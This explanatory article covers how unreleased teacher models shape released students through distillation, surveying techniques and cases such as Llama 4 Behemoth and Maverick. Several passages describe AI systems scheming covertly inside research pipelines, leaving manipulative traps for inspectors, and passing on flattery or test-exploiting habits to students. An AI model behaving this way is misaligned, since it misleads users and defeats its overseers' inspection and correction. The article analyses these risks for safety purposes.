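# Unreleased teacher models and what reaches the public through distillation

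## What is an unreleased teacher model, and why would keeping it internal seem safe?

An unreleased teacher model is an AI model that a developer keeps to itself and uses to train a student model that the public can use. Developers usually do this because large models are expensive to run, and a small model that learns from a large one can keep much of its quality for far less money. The developer trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a technique called distillation. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, distillation dates from a 2015 paper by three researchers at Google, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon now offer it to customers as a service.

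Keeping a teacher model internal is one of the simplest precautions for a developer worried about what the model can do or how it behaves, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. But the teacher shapes the student model, which the developer releases. Keeping the teacher internal therefore keeps its abilities and behavior from the public only to the extent that distillation does not pass them on to the student.

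### Models, training and release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. The weights hold what the model has learned, according to the definition in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for downloadable models. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

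Training sets the model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then rewards it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

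A developer releases a model by letting outsiders use it, either by publishing the weights for download or by running the model on its own servers and letting customers send it requests. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick by publishing its weights. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta had trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly five times as many weights. Behemoth was still in training at the time, and Meta did not release it.

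Much of the argument depends on the difference between a capability, which is something a model can do when it tries, and a disposition, which is something it tends to do, such as refuse, flatter, deceive or exceed its instructions. A model might be capable of writing working malware but disposed to decline. The distinction also applies to ordinary product changes. Meta reports that its models' refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. Llama 3.3 could presumably have answered most of the questions it refused, so the change was mainly in disposition.

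### The case for training a model and not deploying it

People seldom write out the reasoning behind withholding a model, but it comes to something like this:

1. A model does harm through contact with people or with other systems.
2. An unreleased model has no contact with people or systems outside its developer.
3. So an unreleased model does no harm outside its developer.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Model weights are a file, which does nothing until somebody runs it. Even then, the model can cause damage only if a person acts on its answers or it has a tool to act with, such as a browser, an email account, or a terminal. Premise 2 looks true by definition.

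A company that is unsure about a model can also keep its options open by waiting. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later, but publishing weights cannot be undone. Regulation reflects a similar view of release. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about internal use and attach most obligations to external release.

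The first trouble for premise 2 is that "unreleased" does not mean "unused". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect a growing number of the most advanced systems to live this way, possibly for their whole period of service, while doing the company's most valuable work. That work includes making more AI. Providers can use their most capable models to design, train or improve the next ones, a use that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out as potentially concerning. One of the two dangers that Stix and colleagues concentrate on is a system that covertly pursues goals of its own inside the research pipeline and gathers resources there without anyone noticing. (The other is a company that accumulates power unobserved.)

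A defender of the argument could respond to the covert system by proposing tighter confinement. The company would give the model no tools, keep it away from the company's code, and log every question employees ask it. This proposal is coherent, although it would be expensive and would remove most of the reason for building the model.

Distillation still works when the teacher is tightly restricted. The teacher needs no tools, internet connection or goals. It only has to compute next-token probabilities over a large amount of text, or generate text, and it can do this on an isolated machine. The developer then adjusts the student's weights until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's, and releases the student. The public then uses a model that the teacher helped to form, even though the teacher did nothing wrong while isolated.

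The argument fails because no single meaning of "contact" makes both premises true. If it means only direct contact, premise 2 holds, since no member of the public interacts with the teacher, but premise 1 is too strong, because a model might do harm through another model it has shaped. If it also includes indirect contact, premise 1 holds, but premise 2 is false for every model that teaches a released one.

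The argument that keeping the teacher internal is safe needs the extra premise that nothing harmful in the teacher passes to the student. That depends on how training works, and it could be true, or close enough, since students are imperfect copies. The developer can also test the student before release and add refusal training, filters and limits on access. Withholding the teacher may still do a lot of good, but the benefit has to be measured, because it doesn't follow simply from the teacher being unreleased.

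### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is the safety proposal that relies most on premise 2. It comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led the Clarity team at OpenAI and worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation. Olah replied in a comment that it was pretty accurate, credited the name to Nick Cammarata, and said the idea owed much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

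Olah objected that people who worried about AI agents, systems that take actions in the world, had still accepted that somebody must build them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his alternative, which is to train a predictive model on a large body of data and never run it as an agent. Researchers would use interpretability tools to work out what the model had learned, then use that insight to guide their own actions. Olah's example was Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to get a translated sentence, but the microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system.

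Steven Byrnes, a sympathetic commenter on Hubinger's post, attributed the proposal's safety to the AI not modeling the downstream consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. He thought people should build the interface separately rather than have training produce it. He was less sure that the training itself would be safe. He recalled his half-joking proposal to bury the computer in an underground bunker, train the model under encryption, cut the power, and only then dig the machine out and inspect it. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could leave manipulative traps on the hard drive for the people inspecting it.

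Practical doubts have mattered more than this one. Olah himself agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, proposed the game of Go as a test. By then, programs stronger than AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that had beaten the best human players, had been public for some time. Players had revised their views of corner openings after seeing which moves the programs chose, and they reviewed their own games against the programs' estimates of who was winning. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by examining the programs' internals. By 2025 the outlook had improved somewhat. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that existing methods allow versions of microscope AI, depending on the kind of insight wanted, though most scientists lack the necessary combination of machine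 learning, interpretability and subject knowledge.

Filan meant the Go example as a point against microscopes, but it is also a small piece of evidence about teacher models. Human players learned from the Go programs' moves and win estimates without anyone reading the weights.

Distillation and microscope AI both start with a strong model that nobody deploys, but they extract different things from it. With microscope AI, a researcher extracts statements that a person has understood, and that person can decline to publish one that explains how to do something dreadful. (The scheme's safety depends on that person's judgement, since knowledge can be dangerous in human hands too.) In distillation, nobody reads and understands the material before it is passed on. Meta used Behemoth to compute training targets for the majority of Maverick's training data, which was far more than any staff could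 look through, and a list of token probabilities would tell them little even if they did.

### Weights, access and outputs

The phrase "keeping a model internal" covers several different things that a developer might keep.

Releasing the weights gives outsiders the most complete access to a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight when outsiders have its full weights, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input and see the whole probability distribution. Anyone who has all of this can run the model without permission and retrain it, including to remove its refusals.

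Access is the ability to send the model a request and get a reply. The developer still controls the model and can filter requests, keep logs, close an account or switch the model off.

Outputs are whatever the model has already produced, including text, probabilities, and the scores it gave to another model's answers. They can remain after the session ends, and anyone who has a copy can train on it without the weights or access to the model.

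| Arrangement | Weights outside the developer | Access from outside | Outputs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Yes | Yes, with no control by the developer | Yes |
| Hosted service | No | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes |
| Unreleased model that teaches nothing | No | No | Only what the developer publishes |
| Unreleased teacher | No | No | Yes, through their effect on the student |

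Keeping a model internal restricts access to the model and its weights, but not what the developer does with its outputs. A developer that distils the model trains a product on those outputs.

In early 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, sources alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's o1 without permission to build its own chatbot, R1. Full distillation requires access to the teacher's inner workings, which outsiders lacked because o1's weights were not public. But the magazine adds that a student model could still learn quite a bit from a teacher's answers to well-chosen questions. In the alleged case, outsiders obtained the outputs against the developer's wishes. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased teacher, but its developer deliberately passes on its outputs through distillation.

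If the student is open-weight, publishing it also irreversibly publishes part of the teacher. Meta cannot recall the copies of Maverick that people have downloaded, or whatever Maverick learned from Behemoth, even if it keeps Behemoth on its own servers indefinitely or deletes it.

### Two questions about what passes

How much of the teacher reaches the public through the student depends on whether one means the teacher's capabilities or its dispositions. For capabilities, the question is how much of what the teacher can do the student can also do, and how well. For dispositions, it is whether the student picks up any tendency the teacher has to flatter, deceive, or go beyond its instructions. There is no reason to expect the same answer to both questions, and the considerations do not all point the same way.

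The student is usually smaller than its teacher and may lack the capacity for a long mathematical proof, but it needs very little capacity to agree with whatever the user has just said. By this reasoning, a student might be much less capable than its teacher and still have the same dispositions.

The timing of distillation can limit how much of the teacher's behavior the student learns. Meta distilled Behemoth into Maverick during pretraining, then post-trained each model separately on different data. It discarded more than half of the example answers for Maverick as too easy, and 95% of those for Behemoth. Because post-training shapes much of an assistant's behavior, Maverick may have received a good share of Behemoth's knowledge but relatively little of the finished model's behavior. A student trained on a finished assistant's conversations can copy that assistant's behavior directly from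 the text.

Developers distil a model to pass on its capabilities, and they check the result with benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, so they would soon notice if those capabilities had not transferred. A disposition could transfer without anyone intending it or writing a test for it, and a student that had acquired one could get the same benchmark scores as a student that had not.

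## How does one model teach another?

How a developer trains one model on another affects whether anyone could notice an unwanted disposition passing from teacher to student. A person can read text that the teacher writes, but when the teacher supplies probabilities or grades, there may be little to look at except numbers. Six methods cover most current practice, and a developer may use more than one on the same student.

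### Soft targets

Ordinary training uses hard targets. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She poured the milk into the glass". When the model reaches the last word, the hard target gives "glass" a probability of 1 and every other token 0, so "bowl" counts as just as wrong as "Thursday". A well-trained teacher instead produces soft targets, which spread the probability across tokens. With a vocabulary simplified to three tokens, it might give "glass" 0.80, "bowl" 0.15 and "sink" 0.05. A student that matches these probabilities learns that milk often goes into bowls and occasionally down the sink, although neither word appears in the sentence.

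*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the idea in this form and gave distillation its name. Its example is a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier will hardly ever mistake the car for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the car for a carrot. The relative probabilities of the wrong answers show how the teacher generalises, and a hard target discards them.

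Strong teachers are often nearly certain, which causes a practical problem. A network that recognises handwritten digits might give one particular "2" a one-in-a-million chance of being a "3" and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a "7". That ratio says something about the shape of the digit, but both numbers are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a setting called temperature. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each token $i$. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

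$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it to 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the milk sentence, the square roots of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 are about 0.89, 0.39 and 0.22, which rescale to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The order stays the same, but the two wrong tokens now have 41% of the probability instead of 20%, so they count for more in the student's training. The student also runs at $T = 2$ during training and returns to $T = 1$ afterwards, so the wrong tokens don't keep their raised probabilities when it is used.

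The full loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, mixes both kinds of target:

$$L = \alpha \, H(y, q^{(1)}) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2 \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the hard target $y$, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct token. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities $p$ to the student's probabilities $q$, both at temperature $T$. It equals $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ and is zero when the two models agree. The 2015 paper writes this term as a cross-entropy too, which differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. A high temperature shrinks the soft term's influence on the student's weights by roughly $1/T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores it. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms,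 and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the hard targets.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment that bears on what a developer can keep from a student. The researchers trained a small network to recognise digits from a larger network's soft targets, the probabilities it gave to each possible digit, and removed every 3 from the student's training images. At first the student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because it had learned to rate "3" as too unlikely overall. After the researchers corrected that one setting, which they tuned on the test itself, the student read 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. This was a tiny network on an easy task, but the result suggests that removing a subject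 from the student's data may not remove it from what the teacher passes on.

A reviewer could read all of the text used in such training and still miss the teacher's contribution, because the text can be ordinary human writing and the teacher adds only a list of probabilities at each token. The family of models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so a complete list for one position in the text would contain more than 100,000 numbers.

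### Codistillation

In classical distillation, the developer finishes training the teacher before starting on the student. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called codistillation that removes this wait. Several networks with the same architecture train side by side on the same dataset, and none is permanently the teacher. An extra term in each network's loss pulls its predictions toward the average of the others' predictions, starting before any of them has finished learning.

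Anil and colleagues wanted to speed up training. Beyond a certain number of machines, adding more to one training run stops helping, but the extra machines can train a second network that exchanges predictions with the first. They found that the networks could use predictions from versions of each other that were tens of thousands of updates out of date, with little or no harm to the final model.

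Meta uses the same word for a less equal arrangement. It describes teaching in one direction only, from Behemoth, which uses 288 billion of its weights on each token, to Maverick, which uses 17 billion. Only the timing matches the word's original meaning, because Behemoth was still in training while it taught Maverick.

Meta's loss combined Behemoth's soft targets with hard targets, and changed the weight on each as training went on. The announcement gives no formula, but the general form would be

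$$L = \lambda \, L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{hard}}$$

with $\lambda$ varying during training instead of staying fixed like the $\alpha$ above. Meta doesn't say which way the weight moved or what controlled it. Anil and colleagues give one reason a developer might want it to vary. Early in training, when their networks had little to teach each other, the distillation term was of little use and could even be counterproductive, so they switched it on only after training was under way.

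To produce soft targets, a teacher has to process the training text in what engineers call a forward pass, which takes a lot of compute for a model with nearly two trillion weights. But a model in pretraining already runs a forward pass over everything it learns from and computes next-token probabilities. Meta says that codistilling during pretraining amortised the compute needed to produce targets for most of the student's data, presumably because Maverick could use the probabilities that Behemoth's own training was producing. Meta ran extra forward passes through Behemoth for the new data it added for the student.

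The soft targets used in codistillation are no easier to inspect than ordinary ones. Meta says Maverick was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, and storing 100,000 probabilities for each token would take more than two quintillion numbers.

Training the teacher and student at the same time also means that the developer has no finished teacher to test. With two-phase distillation, a safety team could examine the teacher first and decide not to use it. Maverick learned from a succession of unfinished versions of Behemoth, and if Meta found a fault in a later version, that could not change what Maverick had already learned from earlier ones.

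### Answers and reasoning traces

A student can also learn from text the teacher writes. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this method to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush, who distinguished matching a teacher's probabilities at each token from learning whole sequences the teacher generated.

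Each token of a written answer is a hard target, but a student can still learn to approximate the teacher's probabilities from many sampled answers. If the teacher completes the milk sentence a thousand times, about 800 of the completions will end in "glass", 150 in "bowl" and 50 in "sink", and training on all of them pushes the student toward those probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, makes the general point that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. The estimate is very rough for a prompt with only one sampled answer, but the errors tend to even out over a large dataset.

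Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers also train students on these reasoning traces. For example, DeepSeek trained compact Qwen and Llama models on traces from its reasoning model R1, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Unlike an answer alone, a trace can show the student how the teacher broke up a problem, where it checked its work and when it abandoned an approach.

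The developer can also choose which answers to keep. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer samples attempts from a teacher and keeps the successful ones. This works well for problems with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that has to pass tests. Because the failures are removed, the student learns from answers that are better than the teacher's unfiltered output. But the filter checks only the result and not the reasoning, so it also keeps traces that reach the right number by a lucky guess and programs that pass their tests by exploiting a gap in them.

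Synthetic data is the easiest of the routes to inspect because everything the student receives from the teacher is text, but there can be too much of it for people to read. Thinking Machines Lab trained one student on teacher-written responses to 400,000 prompts. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person more than sixteen years of full-time work. Developers can search the text or have another model screen it, although a search finds only what someone thought to look for.

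This route also needs the least access to the teacher, because anyone who can get answers from a model can build a dataset from them, as DeepSeek allegedly did with OpenAI's o1. Companies typically hide the full reasoning traces from users, but *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists several ways to extract them, such as asking the model to criticise and improve a trace the user supplies.

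Thinking Machines Lab points to earlier research in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. If that is typical, style can transfer more easily than knowledge, and a student could sound as confident as its teacher while being less accurate.

### On-policy distillation

A student trained only on its teacher's text learns to continue what a strong model has written. When it runs alone, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. An early mistake can lead to a situation that no training example covered, where the student is more likely to make another. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) borrowed a solution from research on imitation learning. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token the student wrote.

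Thinking Machines Lab compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is like playing without a coach and finding out only at the end whether you won. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of your moves.

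The usual measure is the reverse divergence, so called because it swaps the two models' places in the formula for soft targets:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_S(v \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid s)}{\pi_T(v \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the text the student has written so far, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Training averages this over the positions in the student's text. The order of the two models matters because each divergence is an average weighted by the probabilities of the model named first. The forward version penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher is likely to write, which can push a small student to cover more than it can do well. The reverse version penalises it for giving high probability to things the teacher would seldom write, so the student tends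 to settle on a few good options and lose some variety. Agarwal and colleagues used the forward version in their basic method, tried several others, and found that the best choice depended on the task.

A student that has learned less about milk might give "glass" 0.45, "bowl" 0.15 and "sink" 0.40, while the teacher still gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the student writes "sink", its score for that token is the logarithm of 0.05/0.40, or about −2.08, and training makes "sink" less likely there. If it writes "glass", it scores about +0.58. "Bowl" scores zero because both models give it the same probability. The reverse divergence at that position is 0.57, which is the average of the three scores, weighted by the student's probabilities, with the sign reversed.

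The most common version scores only the token that the student wrote, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026). This takes little compute but gives noisy estimates. Other developers compare the two models over a short list of likely tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, uses the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. DeepSeek compares the models over the whole vocabulary because single-token estimates often make training unstable, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

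The method suits long tasks because the teacher corrects the student at every step, in situations the student actually gets into. A reinforcement learning reward is one number for the whole attempt, whether that takes 100 tokens or 10,000, so it doesn't show where the student went wrong. The teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as arithmetic, overlooking that the ice would melt. The teacher gave bad scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the final wrong answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

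Scoring also takes little compute, because the large teacher can process a finished text in one forward pass while the small student does the slow work of writing. But the student must already be competent, since the teacher cannot raise the score of a token that the student never produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trained its student on written reasoning before starting on-policy distillation. For tasks that involve using tools, the student also needs a live environment to act in.

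On-policy distillation can pass on habits as well as skills. LMSYS (2026) reported an initial experiment in which a student acquired its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, with no reward for getting the task right. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to restore an assistant's ability to follow instructions. Training the 8-billion-weight assistant on internal documents mixed with chat had lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original assistant as the teacher, with prompts unrelated to the documents. The score recovered to 83%, and the assistant kept its new knowledge of the documents.

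The same post calls the reverse divergence "unhackable" because a student can get a good score only by doing what the teacher would probably do. This is an advantage over rewards that a student can earn by cheating, but if the teacher itself cheats, the student scores well by cheating in the same way.

A reviewer can read the student's text and colour each token by its score, as Thinking Machines Lab did in its ice cube example. This works for a mistake confined to a few words, but a slight preference for agreeing with the user might appear only as small differences across thousands of the student's tokens.

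### The teacher as judge

A teacher can influence a student by grading its answers to prompts, without writing text for it or sharing probabilities. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to give highly graded answers. A model that does this grading is called a reward model. The word "distillation" fits this process loosely, since the student learns which answers the teacher grades highly but copies nothing from it.

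Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The student writes a frank answer and a flattering one, and the judge gives the frank answer 7 out of 10 and the flattering one 8. Nobody would notice a one-point difference in a single case. Over thousands of prompts, the same preference could train the student to flatter, even though the judge had never written a flattering sentence.

Judges matter most where no test can settle whether an answer is good. For such tasks, developers have traditionally collected many human ratings and trained a reward model to predict them. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead had the model they were training judge answers against written criteria. They trained its judging along with its answering, and report that this took only a minimal set of human annotations. With fewer human ratings, the standard depends more on the model's own reasoning.

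A judge can also be combined with direct distillation. Agarwal and colleagues trained students on a weighted mixture of a reward and the divergence from a teacher, and used AI feedback as the reward to reduce invented facts. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a less direct method, in which a separate model learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until that model can no longer do so. Judges can filter example answers before the student writes anything. Meta discarded more than half of Maverick's example answers as too easy, using Llama models to select them.

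A reviewer can read the student's answers, the criteria, the grades and, if the judge writes one, its assessment. But a judge's preference is hard to see in any single grade. To find it, the reviewer would have to compare grades across many answers that differ only in the way suspected of affecting them, such as whether they agree with the user. A written assessment may help, but it may not mention everything that affected the grade.

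### Merging several specialists

Much of the distillation that developers reported in 2026 is meant to combine skills rather than to shrink a large model. When developers train one model on mathematics, then on coding, then on using tools, each stage often damages skills learned earlier. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, calls this a see-saw effect. Averaging the weights of separately trained models can produce the same effect. So developers train a specialist model for each field and use all the specialists to teach one student.

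*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, named the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out the steps in *MOPD*. The developer first gives a base model general training on example answers, then trains copies of that model separately with reinforcement learning, one for each field, to produce the specialists. The student starts as another copy of the same model. It attempts tasks from every field, and the matching specialist scores each attempt token by token. In their comparison, simple averaging of weights recovered about a third of the specialists' gains, and distillation recovered about 94%.

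*DeepSeek-V4* gives the general formula for $N$ specialists:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Each $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ is its weight. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists. Storing complete lists of probabilities from all of them would take too much space, so a reviewer would find no probabilities in the stored files. The company instead saves the specialists' internal states from just before the final step and recomputes the probabilities when training the student.

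Unlike the unreleased teachers people tend to imagine, these specialists are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, according to Hugging Face. Ma and colleagues found that this shared origin is important for stable training, because the student and its teachers already make similar predictions for most tokens at the start. A developer may keep such teachers internal simply because it regards them as intermediate products, not for safety reasons. Outsiders still cannot test them, and a specialist that had learned to exploit flaws in its coding tests would favor the same exploits when scoring the student's code.

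Some mergers deliberately include dispositions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one trained for reasoning and for tasks that require action, the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. A routing rule chooses which teacher scores each attempt based on the kind of task. The rule matters for safety because if it sent every tool-using task to the first teacher, the student would learn caution only in conversation and would have to apply it to its actions without a teacher's help.

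A developer can also use one model as both teacher and student. Hugging Face describes how the coding software company Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to a model's input, then uses the hinted model to teach the same model without the hint. The student learns to behave as though the hint were there. A person can read the hint, so it is unusually clear what the student is meant to learn, but the student also picks up the rest of the teacher's behaviour.

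### The routes compared

| Route | Signal at each token | Access to the teacher | Can a person read what passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Probabilities over the vocabulary | Its probabilities | The text, yes; the teacher's part is only numbers |
| Codistillation | Probabilities, often mixed with the correct token | Its probabilities during its own training | As for soft targets, and the teacher is still changing |
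| Answers and reasoning traces | One token that the teacher wrote | Its text only | Yes, if anyone has time to read it |
| On-policy distillation | A score, or a comparison of probabilities, for the student's text | Its probabilities on text the student wrote | The student's text and the scores, but no text from the teacher |
| Teacher as judge | Usually none; one grade for a whole answer | Its grades or choices | The grades and any written reasons; a preference shows only across many cases |
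| Merged specialists | As for on-policy distillation, from a specialist matched to the task | The probabilities of every specialist | As for on-policy distillation, plus the rule that assigns the teachers |

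## Which released models had an unreleased teacher?

A finished model contains no record of its teacher. Behemoth can't be identified from Maverick's weights, for example. Outsiders mostly depend on what developers disclose, so the evidence ranges from detailed technical accounts to a rumor that a chief executive has denied. The table lists the main cases as of October 2026, strongest evidence first.

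| Released model | Possible teacher | Evidence | What happened to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta's technical account | Never released |
| DeepSeek-V3 | An internal version of R1 | DeepSeek's technical report | DeepSeek released R1 within a month |
| DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and similar models | Specialists in single fields | The developers' technical reports | Intermediate products |
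| Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta's summary, but not its technical account | Never released |
| Gemma 2 (two smaller sizes), Gemma 3 | A larger model | Google confirms a teacher but does not name it | Unknown |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI's internal models | OpenAI's wording is ambiguous | Partly released |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Outsiders' guesses | Restricted access |
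| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Timing only | Google dropped the release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Opus | Analysts claimed it and Anthropic's chief executive denied it | Never released |

### Llama 4 Behemoth

On April 5, 2025, Meta announced the Llama 4 models and released Maverick, with 400 billion weights, and Scout, with 109 billion. It held back Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion, because that model was still training.

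Behemoth certainly taught Maverick and probably taught Scout, but Meta's announcement is inconsistent about Scout. Its opening summary credits distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both models, while the passage that explains the codistillation names only Maverick. This may just be loose drafting, but Meta reports about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, so the two had different training runs and a description of one need not fit the other. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Meta distilled Behemoth's logits into both models, but it gives no source and may have relied on the same announcement.

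Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the launch had slipped to June and then to "fall or later". According to Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Some staff also worried that Behemoth would not live up to Meta's public claims about it, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?*

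On July 14 the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of poor internal performance. Testing had stopped after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab in June. In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, the newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said that a few of the lab's leaders, including Meta's new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favor of a closed model. The newspaper did not say that Meta had abandoned it, though many people read the report that way. A Meta spokesperson would not comment on Behemoth but told TechCrunch, according to AiNews, that the company had not released everything it had developed in the past and expected to go on training both open and closed models.

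Meta did not release Behemoth. In August 2026, Siegler still cited it as an example of the trouble a company can cause itself by talking about a model before it is ready.

Patel and colleagues attribute the failure partly to attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. Meta reduced it by dividing the text into blocks and restricting attention in most layers to the current block. With eight equal blocks, this cuts the computation in those layers to about an eighth. But in those layers the first token in a block cannot draw on the sentence before it, and Behemoth had trouble with any chain of reasoning longer than one block. The analysts believe Meta lacked the tests to reveal this.

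They also blame two changes that Meta made during the training run. One was to how tokens were matched with experts, the groups of weights that the model switches between. At first each expert chose which tokens to process, which keeps all the experts in use during training but works badly when the finished model writes one token at a time. Meta switched to choosing experts for each token, and the analysts think Behemoth ended up worse than if it had trained that way from the start. Meta also replaced public web data with pages from its own crawler, then struggled to clean and deduplicate them.

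Some of these flaws would not reach a student. Maverick learned from Behemoth's probabilities and did not have to copy its architecture, so Patel and colleagues think Meta bypassed some of the bad design choices. Bad data is harder to escape, because if Behemoth had learned a falsehood from a poorly cleaned web page, its probabilities would have favored that falsehood, and Maverick could have learned it without seeing the page.

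### Google's small models

Google has distilled small models from larger ones since its first Gemini generation. Its technical report on that generation describes Gemini Nano, a model for phones, as distilled from larger Gemini models. Nano reached Google's Pixel phones in December 2023, two months before the public could use Gemini Ultra, the largest model. The report does not specify which larger models Google used to distill Nano, so Ultra may have been an unreleased teacher during those two months.

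Google made the clearest disclosure when it named Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the public could already use, as the teacher of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its report on Gemini 2.5 describes distillation for Flash and smaller models but does not name the teacher in that passage.

Google also publishes the weights of a family of small models called Gemma. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained the two smaller sizes, with about 2 and 9 billion weights, on the probabilities of a large teacher, and the 27-billion-weight version without one. In 2025 Google extended distillation to every size of Gemma 3. To save space, its researchers sampled 256 tokens from the teacher's probabilities at each position, about a thousandth of the vocabulary, and set the probability of the rest to zero. They did not name either teacher. Each could have been a Gemini model that customers were already using, or one that Google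 never offered to anyone.

Google has disclosed less about its newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Flash as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as "based on" Gemini 3 Flash. Neither document mentions distillation. The phrase could mean that one model taught the other, that Google trained an existing network further, or that the two share an architecture and training data. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

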